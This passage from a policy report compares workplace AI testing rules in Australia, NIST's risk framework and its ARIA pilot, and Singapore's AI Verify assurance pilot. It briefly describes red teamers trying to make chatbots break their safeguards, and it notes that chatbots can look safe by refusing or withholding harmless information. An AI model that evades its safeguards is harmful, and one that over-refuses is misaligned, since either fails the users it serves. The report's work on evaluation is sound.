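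Safe Work Australia takes the wider view that designers of AI and digital technologies, including software and applications, have duties under the model laws. They must decide a product's intended use and limits, identify hazards, control the risks, and inform the businesses that use it. The Australian Government also considers that suppliers of workplace software must make it safe. Both views are reasonable, but neither body cites a court decision, and a supplier facing prosecution would point this out. An overseas developer whose model runs on servers abroad could also dispute that it has imported or supplied anything.

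Even where the duty clearly applies, it covers safety only when people use the product for a purpose it was designed for. A developer might test a chatbot thoroughly as a writing aid and still have no evidence about how it performs when a manager uses it to rank staff for redundancy, so the employer would have to test that use.

Britain takes a similar approach. Its Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires makers and suppliers of articles for use at work to carry out "such testing and examination as may be necessary". The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, expects employers to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Like Safe Work Australia, it prescribes no particular AI test. However, it tells employers that their controls should deal with cyber security threats, whereas the Australian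 fact sheet mostly treats poor cyber security as a cause of leaked personal information. The British wording more directly suggests a useful test for a robot that someone could take over remotely.

### Using consultation to write test criteria

Employers have to consult workers before introducing technology that may affect health and safety. Safe Work Australia's main reason is that consultation helps to identify risks and decide how to manage them. Consultation can also determine what to test, which the guidance doesn't specify. Workers know where a system's assumptions differ from the actual job, and a specific complaint often needs little work to become an acceptance criterion.

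The following examples are invented, as are their pass marks:

| What a worker reports | Acceptance criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A home carer has five minutes to reach a client twenty minutes away | Planned travel time covers the real journey on at least 95% of trips | Compare 200 planned trips with the times carers recorded |
| A warehouse target ignores the time needed to fetch a ladder | The target for high shelves includes the ladder | Time 50 picks from high shelves at a safe pace |
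| Call-centre software marks staff as idle while they write up a distressing call | It marks fewer than 1 in 100 write-ups as idle | Compare a week of idle flags with staff notes |
| Nobody on the night shift knows who can change a bad roster | Staff can get an unsafe shift changed before it starts | Send trial requests at night and at weekends |

A developer who tested only the model would miss all of these problems, because the model could be following its instructions exactly. The last row tests whether the human review that everyone is relying on actually exists at three in the morning, rather than testing the model.

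Consultation has limits as a source of tests. A nurse can tell that her own roster is exhausting, but not that the tool gives more night shifts to older nurses, because she doesn't see everyone's shifts. Workers who fear for their jobs may keep quiet, and a casual worker may have left before anyone asks. The model Act also only requires an employer to give workers a reasonable chance to influence the decision and to take their views into account, so it can still reject the pass mark they suggest. An employer that settles for a pass mark of 80% on the home carers' trips, say, should at least have to explain why one trip in five can run late.

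### The AI WHS scorecard

The Centre for Work Health and Safety, a research body of the New South Wales (NSW) government, supported an earlier attempt to give employers a more structured list of risks, the AI work health and safety (WHS) scorecard. In *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues (2022) describe how they developed it.

The researchers began with the AI Canvas, a planning sheet that businesses use to judge whether an AI project is commercially worthwhile. It breaks a project into parts such as the prediction the system makes, the data it needs and the action that follows. The researchers compared these parts with Australia's AI ethics principles and the principles of good work design. Wherever a stage of a project could conflict with a principle, they looked for a possible harm to workers. They then interviewed organisations that had adopted AI to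 test and add to the list of harms. The resulting matrix arranges the risks by stage, from the first idea through development to everyday use.

Arranging risks by stage is useful because some are much easier to fix early. With the rostering tool, a hospital might ask at the outset whether software should allocate night shifts at all. During development, it could check whether old rosters contain unfair patterns that the tool would learn. Once the tool is running, it could check whether nurses can challenge a shift.

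The scorecard is still a way to find risks and sets no pass marks for a particular system. The research behind it was qualitative and did not measure whether workplaces using the scorecard have fewer injuries. The scorecard also predates the widespread use of AI agents, so an employer would need to add risks such as an agent changing hundreds of rosters before anyone notices.

### The New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act

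New South Wales has gone beyond guidance and legislated on digital work systems. In 2022, a committee of its parliament reported on how technology was changing work, after receiving 53 submissions, holding seven public hearings and visiting an Amazon distribution centre. The NSW Government presented its Bill as a response to the committee's recommendations on digital systems and their effects on workers' mental health. Parliament passed the Bill on 12 February 2026, according to *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), written for the employers' group Business NSW.

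The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". An earlier version also included "software". Parliament dropped the word over concerns that it might cover ordinary email and messaging, according to the law firm alliance L&E Global (2026). The definition is still very broad. A spreadsheet formula that ranks casual staff by last month's sales is an algorithm, so a café that uses the formula to decide who works on Saturday has a digital work system.

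There are two new duties in the version that the lower house passed, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*. An addition to section 19 makes clear that an employer's general duty of care includes risks from its use of digital work systems. A new section 21A then deals with systems that allocate work. The employer has to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. It also has to "consider" whether the allocation creates any of four risks:

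- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

The government made this sound stricter when it announced that employers would have to ensure their tools do not lead to these harms. The text requires an employer to ensure safety but only to consider the four named risks. The employer can't ignore a risk that would injure someone, since the wider duty still applies. But if it considers a metric, finds it unreasonable and keeps it anyway, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the metric put someone's health or safety at risk.

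Section 21A also applies only to the allocation of work. A camera system that scores workers' posture but never assigns a task would come under the general duty in section 19, and its owner would not have to go through the list.

#### What union officials can inspect

The most disputed part of the Act concerns WHS entry permit holders, who are union officials with a permit from the Industrial Relations Commission to enter workplaces. Permit holders who suspect a breach of safety law will be able to require the employer to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a relevant digital work system. They must first give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state regulator, SafeWork NSW.

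Officials could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* states this and describes the right to assistance as the new part. An official can see a missing guard rail without help, but finding out why a nurse was given six night shifts in a row requires someone to log in, export the records and explain the settings.

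It is less clear whether an official could ask for a test. Past rosters show what the tool did with last month's requests, but somebody would have to enter a new case and run it to learn what the tool would do if three nurses fell ill at once. The words "access and inspect" may or may not cover such a test, and the regulator's guidelines are the obvious place to settle this.

#### Whether the Act is in force

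Most of the Act, including the duties, was not in force by the middle of 2026, and there has been no sign of a start date since. Only the provisions for preparing the guidelines began when the Act received assent on 18 February. SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. The new inspection power can't start until at least a month after the first guidelines come out.

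The delay is of limited benefit to employers because the general duty of care already applies to digital systems. The law firm Holding Redlich describes section 21A as a clarification that allocating work digitally is a potential safety risk. A hospital that injures a nurse with a reckless roster could already face prosecution.

### What an employer would have to measure

The Act sets no limit on shifts, targets or cameras, so "excessive" and "unreasonable" have to acquire a meaning in each workplace. The LSJ, a journal for NSW lawyers, expects compliance to depend on governance, system design and whether an employer can explain how the allocation works in practice. An employer could explain it best with measurements. For the rostering tool, they might look like this:

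| Risk to consider | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads | Rest between shifts, nights in a row and overtime, for each nurse | Legal limits, and the rosters that managers wrote before |
| Metrics | How often a score penalises a nurse for events outside her control | A manager's reading of a sample of cases |
| Surveillance | What the tool records, how often, and who looks at it | The least information that would produce a safe roster |
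| Discrimination | Night shifts and refused requests by age, sex, disability and caring duties | The pattern that nurses' own availability would explain |

Section 21A protects the health and safety of "a worker", so averages are not enough. A ward of 50 nurses could average 38 hours a week with 48 of them working 37.25 hours and the other two working 56. A report giving only the average would not show the two nurses most likely to have an accident. The employer also needs the worst cases, identified by name so that a manager can act on them.

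Discrimination is harder to measure because results for small groups vary a lot by chance. Suppose 10 of the 50 nurses are over 55, and in one month they work 52 of the ward's 200 night shifts, when an even share would be 40. How unusual this is depends on how nights are assigned. If the tool assigned every night separately and at random, the older nurses would get 52 or more only about 2% of the time. But hospitals often assign nights in blocks. With blocks of four, the older nurses got 13 of 50 blocks, and chance alone would give them at least that many about 19% of the time. One month of data is therefore not enough, and the hospital would need to collect data for longer or test the tool on invented staff who differ only in age. New York City sets the comparison for its audits of hiring tools in advance, but here each employer has to choose one and defend it.

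Collecting the data for these tests could itself become excessive monitoring. To check for discrimination, a hospital needs data on age, disability and family duties, and to check workloads, it needs detailed records of when people work. An employer could reduce the problem by having a small team hold the data and keeping it from line managers.

### Where unions and employers disagree

Employers' most prominent objection is about privacy. Business NSW warned in *Heavy-Handed AI Rules Set to Slug NSW Business* (2026) that the Bill would open AI tools, basic scheduling software and company emails to union officials. Ten industry bodies said in a joint statement, reported by Dynamic Business, that the Bill would put sensitive personal data at risk and disrupt major projects.

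Unions see their access as part of making safety law work. In a submission to a national review of the model laws, the Australian Council of Trade Unions, or ACTU (2026), argued that registered unions and safety representatives are central to making the law work. The existing inspection right also weakens the employers' case, since it already let officials look at digital systems relevant to a suspected breach. Employers can fairly answer that looking at a screen is different from having a manager open the database behind it. The notice period and the removal of "software" address some of their concerns. Whether the guidelines address the rest will depend on details such as whether officials can see the records of workers unconnected to the complaint.

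The law firm Mallesons says Parliament accepted important changes from opposition parties before passing the Bill. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, still thought the Bill should not have passed. But he told a trade publication, in remarks republished by Mondaq, that he was grateful for its "hard-fought guardrails".

Business NSW also argued that the state "should not charge ahead of the rest of the country". A company with staff in five states would rather test its rostering tool once than against five sets of rules. The NSW Government responded with a clause that requires the minister to review the state's provisions if Safe Work Australia develops model laws on substantially the same subject. The minister must consider, among other things, whether the model laws protect workers better. The review might not change anything, though, and a company would have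 to comply with the state's version in the meantime.

Celia Antonovsky, chair of the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body, made a different criticism. She said fatigue and psychological injury are the same "whether a task is assigned by a human or machine". That is true of the injury, and matches Safe Work Australia's own approach, but it is less true of the test. A manager who writes a cruel roster affects one ward, while a faulty software setting can affect every ward in the state on the same night. Staff can also ask a manager for her reasons. These differences justify extra checks on software, even if the limit on night shifts should be the same for both.

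Australian Council of Trade Unions secretary Melissa Donnelly told a parliamentary committee on AI that existing rules do too little to protect workers from surveillance, job losses, and having AI trained on their work without their proper agreement (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). She called for a regulator with enforcement powers over AI at work.

Employers reply that good practice doesn't need another regulator. The Business Council of Australia's voluntary guide, *Getting it right*, recommends human oversight and a workforce that is "skilled, consulted and shares in the gains". Unions and employers therefore use similar words about consultation, and the Australian Government's *Bring your people along* also calls it essential. But unions want someone who can act when an employer doesn't consult. A voluntary guide can't provide that. Safety regulators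 can already act, because consulting workers is a legal duty.

The debate is now national. During consultation on the model laws, Safe Work Australia heard that unions wanted stronger rights to consultation and representation, while businesses wanted simple, industry-specific laws. The review came out on 19 October 2026 and, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), recommends stronger consultation rights and a national strategy on AI covering surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. These risks are similar to those in the NSW Act. Industry-specific testing rules could suit both sides, because a code for warehouses could specify how to time a pick and one for hospitals could specify how to check a roster.

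## The United States: the NIST framework and its trial of testing with users

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and "non-sector-specific", so it has no instructions for timing a warehouse pick or checking a hospital roster. NIST asks each organisation to describe its own setting and then test the system with that setting in mind. Australia's 2024 standard aligns with this framework.

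The framework has four functions. Testing depends mostly on "map", in which the organisation describes the context, and "measure", in which it evaluates the system. The other two are "govern", which covers policies and responsibilities, and "manage", which covers the response to risks.

### From describing the context to testing in it

A hospital following NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) would first record what its rostering tool is for, who will use it and where (Map 1.1). It would also record how much risk it will accept (1.5), how it ensures staff can use the tool competently (3.4), how people oversee the tool (3.5), and how likely and serious each effect is (5.1). This gives a fuller account of context than the twelve yes/no questions in the Australian guidance. The hospital would then make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

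Measure 2.3 is the clause that ties testing to this description. Under it, an AI system's performance or assurance criteria are to be measured "qualitatively or quantitatively and demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".

How much testing Measure 2.3 requires depends largely on how the hospital interprets the word "similar". The hospital could replay last winter's leave requests on the supplier's computer, ask one ward manager to try the tool on a quiet afternoon, or run it on two wards for a month. It could describe any of these as similar to deployment, but only the month on the wards is likely to reveal that tired managers approve rosters without reading them. Measure 2.3 also sets no pass mark and doesn't specify who should do the testing. Because a qualitative measurement is enough, a manager's written impressions might count.

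Some neighbouring clauses are stricter. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation shows that the system can fail safely and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, though it sets that tolerance itself. Under Measure 1.1, it documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure, which at least makes the gaps visible. But NIST lets organisations select from the clauses, so an organisation could use the framework without applying Measure 2.3.

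NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions. In *Measure*, the part on testing, organisations define their own "acceptable limits" for performance. NIST also warns in *Measure* that AI systems transfer poorly from the environment they were developed in, so local evaluations are necessary. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, lists the suggestions for Measure 2.3, which include testing in "non-optimized conditions" and documenting how the test setting differs from the real one.

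That last suggestion is the most useful. If the hospital records that permanent staff tested the tool by day and that agency staff will use it at night, the next test should clearly be with agency staff at night.

### ARIA's three levels

Through its ARIA programme, NIST tried to work out what testing under realistic conditions would involve. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing methods do not estimate real-world failures. In the 2024 pilot, every application was to go through all three of ARIA's levels: model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. The field tests were meant to show whether ordinary users meet harmful or helpful content, whether they notice it, and what they intend to do next.

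Whether users notice mistakes is easy to overlook. A hospital that relies on complaints to find bad rosters will miss every mistake its staff don't recognise.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. All were chatbots built for one or more of three scenarios. Each scenario used a harmless subject as a stand-in for a more serious risk, partly because NIST did not want to test with real personal information.

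| Scenario | Risk it stands for | Example of a failure | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Leaks of private or dangerous information | The chatbot gives away an ending | 3 |
| Meal Planner | Worse results for some groups of users | It suggests food to which the user is allergic | 8 |
| Pathfinder (travel) | False statements made with confidence | It invents a landmark | 5 |

A chatbot could also fail by withholding information it should have given. One that refused to discuss television at all would never reveal a spoiler, but it would still break the rules. Refusing everything is the easiest way for a chatbot to look safe, so any test of a cautious chatbot needs to check whether it withholds too much.

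The red teamers had instructions to break the safeguards, for instance by getting the travel chatbot to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. The field testers, who were volunteers from the federal government, planned a meal or trip of their own choosing, exchanged as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Under the plan, nobody told them which application they were using.

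### How the answers became a score

NIST had seven annotators judge the conversations. They made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues, noting, for example, whether the chatbot had broken a safeguard or given out-of-date information. The testers' questionnaires provided a second set of judgements.

NIST combines the two in the Contextual Robustness Index. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). The index is therefore a tree, with an overall score at the top and the individual answers at the bottom.

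*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. If a tester rates a chatbot 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, the answer becomes a score of 1.67, and a rating of 4 becomes 5. The method then combines the answers into a score for each question, the question scores into one for each group of judges, and the two groups' scores into one for each level of testing. Most of these steps use averages, but the field testers' answers are combined using medians. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so a good model test can't cancel out a bad field test.

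NIST published scores for three applications, one per scenario:

| | Travel | TV | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and a different task. The rows within a column are more informative.

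### What the field tests added

The field test of the travel chatbot revealed problems that the model test had missed. Annotators gave the chatbot 0, the best possible score, for both response quality and up-to-date information when it answered scripted prompts. When people planned their own trips, the scores worsened to 2.57 and 2.81.

The script had only five travel questions, and a longer one might have found the same fault without any field testers. If one answer in five were out of date, all five answers would still be current about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The field testers also brought their own questions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the user from the effect of the question. Bean and colleagues avoided this problem in their medical study by giving the same scenarios to the models directly and to people using them.

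The combined scores also exaggerate the gap. In the field tests, annotators answered extra questions, including one about irrelevant content on which every application did badly. On the five questions common to both levels, the travel chatbot's average still rises clearly, from 0.72 to 2.13, but the TV chatbot's rises only from 2.29 to 2.88.

The TV field test did add the users' opinion. They rated the chatbot at the exact midpoint of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, although the model test had found nothing wrong with the quality of its responses. The typical tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but annotators recorded some broken safeguards. Perhaps the testers missed the spoilers, which is easy to do with a series you haven't seen. But withholding harmless information also counted as a broken safeguard, which would fit with users finding the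 answers incomplete. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of failure.

The meal planner had the opposite result. It did poorly in the model test, but its users were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users missed faults that annotators caught, the application handled single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts did not resemble real use. The pilot could not show which is right, but the prompts give some support to the last two. Several are worded as follow-ups, such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", and would make little sense if the script sent each one on its own. The first explanation is the most worrying, because a user who overlooks an allergen could be hurt.

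### How far to trust the numbers

The scores are sensitive to choices that look minor. For the TV chatbot, the scores on the five questionnaire items behind the user score were 5, 5, 5, 1.67 and 0. NIST used their median, 5. Had it used their average, 3.33, the field-test score would have dropped from 4.29 to 3.46, and the overall score would have been the red-teaming score, 3.55. The chatbot's biggest problem would then have appeared to be attackers rather than dissatisfied users.

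Another oddity is that the annotators' scores for irrelevant content in the field tests were nearly identical (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42) for three unrelated applications. This probably comes from how NIST collected or processed the labels. The category behind that score had only 65 annotations in total, from two people, so the finding that chatbots pad their answers is weaker than it looks.

Even the basic question of whether a safeguard had failed was hard to settle. Of 964 initial annotations, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". The other 223 had no answer because of the response to an earlier question. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers, but only 18% (49 of 267) in a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated". If the pass mark were "under 20%", the applications would fail on the initial labels and pass on the calibrated ones. Both figures include conversations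 in which red teamers were trying to cause failures, so neither is a failure rate for ordinary use.

After the testing was over, NIST also chose which questions would count towards the score. That is reasonable in a research pilot, but an organisation deciding whether to deploy a system should choose the questions before testing, for the same reason it should fix its pass mark in advance.

The framework calls for testing with "associated measures of uncertainty", but the pilot's scores have none. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using the scores to rank models.

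#### Small samples and high costs

The three published scores draw on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. If a fault affects 1 user in 10, there is about a 14% chance that none of 19 testers will encounter it. If it affects 1 in 100, the chance is about 83%. These figures assume that every tester used the same application, so the real chance of missing a fault was probably higher.

Schwartz and colleagues hoped the full programme would have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. With 3,000 testers, a fault that affects 1 user in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, although somebody still has to recognise it.

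Greenberg and colleagues warn that this kind of evaluation may need substantial upfront investment in studies with people, specialised staff and infrastructure. One engineer could usually run the model tests, but the other two levels needed recruits, questionnaires and people to read the conversations, and the field tests also needed ethical approval. NIST gives no cost per application, so a regulator considering whether to require field tests can't use the pilot to estimate what they would cost.

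A hospital could copy the cheapest useful part, though, by asking ward managers what they thought of each roster and having someone else check the same rosters for errors. If a manager was happy with a roster that the checker rejected, the hospital would have found a mistake that its human review doesn't catch.

#### Artificial scenarios

The pilot used spoilers as a stand-in for secrets, but a chatbot may not protect both in the same way. A developer might train a model to protect medical records but not spoilers, and a person trying to steal records will work harder than a volunteer trying to get a spoiler. The pilot did not test whether its results for spoilers also apply to real secrets.

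The setting was artificial too. Federal volunteers chatted in English about dinner, without the pressure of a night shift, and faced no consequences if the answer was wrong. On the questionnaire, they reported how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but people don't always do what they intend. The pilot had no workplace scenario, though NIST mentions in a design document that the programme might later look at risks to the workforce.

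The results were also about a year old when they were published. Schwartz and colleagues scheduled the testing for September and October 2024, and the report came out in November 2025.

### Where NIST's work stands in late 2026

The 2023 framework is still in use while NIST revises it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, is an obvious candidate for change, and Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, might change as well. Measure 2.3 mentions none of these subjects, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to alter it. NIST will update the playbook only after it finishes revising the framework.

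ARIA has moved from running tests to explaining how others can run them. Schwartz and colleagues had planned a first full evaluation for spring 2025, but no results have appeared. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST never meant the programme for oversight or certification, so no company needs an ARIA score to sell its product.

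NIST has also been drafting more general advice on testing. NIST (2025) released an outline for a future standard, intended to help people design tests for specific systems and cases. In August 2026 it published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), whose name comes from "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The draft describes a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and assembles a set of tests for whatever it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". Public comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

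The draft accounts for context, but it is a management-based approach, like Australia's guardrail 4. Two hospitals with the same rostering tool could follow all four stages and end up with different tests because they began with different objectives. This is useful if their wards differ, but it also allows a hospital to choose its objectives to get an easier test.

Other NIST work focuses on the model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes advice on making benchmark results statistically sound, which would help with scores that, like ARIA's, are reported without uncertainty estimates. Kelley's (2026) *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. If developers never see the data, their models can't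 have trained on it, and few deployers could arrange that themselves. A hospital could use such a grade to choose between models, but it would still have to find out on its own wards whether managers catch a bad roster.

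## Singapore: testing the application rather than the model

Singapore's voluntary guidance concentrates on how the finished product behaves in use, which a grade for a model leaves out. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind most of this guidance, launched AI Verify with the country's data protection commission in 2022. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes AI Verify as a framework and toolkit for assessing AI systems against internationally recognised principles. Much of AI Verify is a checklist of processes. It can show that a hospital has a testing procedure, but somebody still has to choose and run the tests.

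In 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, set out to learn how companies do that.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The pilot began in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. The participants covered ten industries, including healthcare, banking and technology. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five for the public. Sixteen were already in use, seven of them by only a limited group of users.

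An outside firm had to test the application as well as any model inside it. The deployers decided which risks mattered. They were most often concerned about inaccurate, incomplete or unstable output (15 applications), followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use (nine each). Unfair bias was a concern for five.

The measures that followed were quite specific:

| Application | Risk | Measure |
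|---|---|---|
| Public health chatbot | Unsafe content | How well it blocks requests outside its policy, on a point scale |
| Airport chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Bank's email drafting tool | Inaccurate or unstable drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements, and similarity between drafts from the same input |
| Anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccurate reports | Whether key amounts, dates and names are present and correct |

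None of these would be much use in another row. The airport's refusal rate can't tell a bank whether its tool invents investment advice.

### Generic benchmarks and home-made test data

Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. The AI Verify Foundation explains that benchmarks suited general risks but could not test answers drawn from a deployer's own documents. Translation was another exception. The Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) reports that testers used a public set of 997 sentences to check a search platform's translations. A public set suits this task because a good translation of an everyday sentence varies little between companies.

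Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating tailored test data. The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries from the anti-money-laundering assistant, removed some values and made some numbers wrong. Another firm, Verify AI, had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. This is quick, but the questions tend to be ones the document answers, and drivers will also ask about things it leaves out.

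Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks. Most testers used a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare failures. Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes in the pilot report that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts per risk category. It actually takes about 92,000. If 1 prompt in 10,000 triggers a failure, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of triggering it at least once ($1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$). IMDA has since repeated the 10,000 figure in its own guidance, and a company that runs only that many prompts would miss such a failure more than a third of the time.

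The participants' choices are decent evidence that generic benchmarks did not cover what they needed to know. Those choices are weaker evidence that tailored tests find more faults, because the pilot's published results do not include both kinds of test on the same application. The closest thing to such a comparison took place in a hospital.

### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

Changi General, a public hospital in Singapore, built a tool that summarises colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on any tissue removed, then recommends follow-up under US guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the tool widely without a person checking every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric, but was unsure whether the scores matched a specialist's judgement.

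A standard summary score may give every fact equal weight. A summary that gets seven of eight facts right would then score 87.5%, even if the eighth is the number of polyps and getting it wrong makes the whole summary useless.

The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes what the consulting firm SoftServe did instead:

1. Hospital staff and specialists prepared correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports. Each answer had eight key facts, such as the size of the largest growth, and the right recommendation.
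2. The tool processed the same reports, and a script compared its eight facts with the correct ones.
3. The script also compared the tool's recommendation with the specialists'.
4. SoftServe wrote the guidelines out as a program, to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the tool had extracted.

The metric was therefore the share of exact matches for each fact and for the recommendation. Checking them separately shows where an error comes from. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the tool has misapplied the guidelines. If the facts are wrong, it has misread the report.

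The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but published some observations. The most useful is that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has either a large polyp or many polyps. A tool that misreads the size will still give the right recommendation for a patient who has many. A test that checks only the recommendation would miss the error, which could harm another patient.

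The test also had faults. SoftServe's version of the guidelines left out some unusual cases. The hospital slightly changed the tool's instructions to let a script read the facts, so the tested version was not quite the original. With a sample of 100 documents, even a perfect score could not have ruled out an error rate of nearly 3%, and the AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that a sample of this size cannot capture how much such reports vary.

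Still, the testing took around 30 hours and cost very little in computing, so other hospitals could copy it. A hospital that relied on doctors to catch wrong summaries would also need a trial to check whether they do, because SoftServe's tests did not involve doctors using the tool. NIST designed its field tests to answer this kind of question.

### Automated judges and expert reviewers

SoftServe could use a simple script because its eight facts had definite answers. Free text is harder to mark, and most testers had a second language model judge some of the output. Human review was about as common. The pilot report's table lists 14 applications with human review and 13 with a model as judge, but its text reverses the two numbers.

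Testers also need to check an automated judge, because it can miss bad answers and flag good ones. If bad answers are rare, most of the answers it flags may be good, as with the false alarms in Australia's factory example. If experts mark a sample of the same answers, including some that the judge passed, testers can estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake and correct for both.

The judge's instructions also matter. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a "faithfulness" score can measure whether the source supports a statement or only whether it doesn't contradict it. If a staff handbook never mentions parking, a chatbot that invents a free parking scheme for nurses fails the first test but passes the second.

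Participants concluded that models are often needed as judges because people can't read everything, but that experts must be involved throughout. Experts choose which risks to test, define what counts as a good answer, label the test data and check the judge. The pilot also showed that teams underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. A specialist who labels 100 reports once may not be available to do it again after every change.

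### What outsiders can learn from the pilot

IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, so nobody outside the 17 pairs can say how many applications did badly or whether anyone withdrew one. Confidentiality probably persuaded banks and hospitals to take part, but the organisers could have asked for anonymous totals, such as the number of applications that missed a pass mark.

The participants were also volunteers, and companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most. Some of the lessons come from firms that sell testing, which benefit if deployers decide they need tailored tests and outside help. The reasoning from the hospital case is still sound, because anyone can follow it without trusting SoftServe.

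Several participants wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The pilot could not provide such standards because each pair designed its own test, and tailored tests are hard to compare.

The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It has since added case studies from areas such as education and legal services.

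### The Starter Kit

IMDA turned the lessons into a manual for testing applications built on large language models (LLMs), the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The current version, 1.0, came out in January 2026 after more than 60 companies commented on a draft. The kit is voluntary and mostly covers tests before deployment. The draft covered four risks, and version 1.0 adds a fifth, bias in decisions.

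For some risks, IMDA recommends ready-made "core benchmarks":

| Risk | Core benchmarks in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Facts about Singapore, its law, and Southeast Asia (all still in development in January 2026) |
| Bias in decision making | None, because each use has its own definition of fairness |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate for Western settings; Singaporean and Southeast Asian versions in development |
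| Data leakage | None, because the sensitive data differs between applications |
| Adversarial prompts | Several sets of known attacks, mainly as reference points to adapt |

The kit has no single set of baseline tests that every application must pass. IMDA uses "baseline" to mean the pass mark that each organisation sets for itself, and it rejects a universal one.

#### Adapting the tests

A user starts by listing what people will do with the application, then checks which of the five risks could arise and keeps those that could cause serious harm or legal trouble. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot for staff and considers data leakage a lesser concern there because the chatbot is internal. That is doubtful, since an employee might use it to look up a colleague's illness. One pair in the pilot tested an internal chatbot for leaks for much the same reason. IMDA does suggest a small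 test even for risks that seem minor.

IMDA encourages organisations to write their own test questions, including common ones and ones where a wrong answer would be serious. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, though these numbers are low for anything dangerous.

For longer answers, the tester splits the text into separate claims and calculates two scores:

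$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{accurate claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accurate claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the expected answer}}$$

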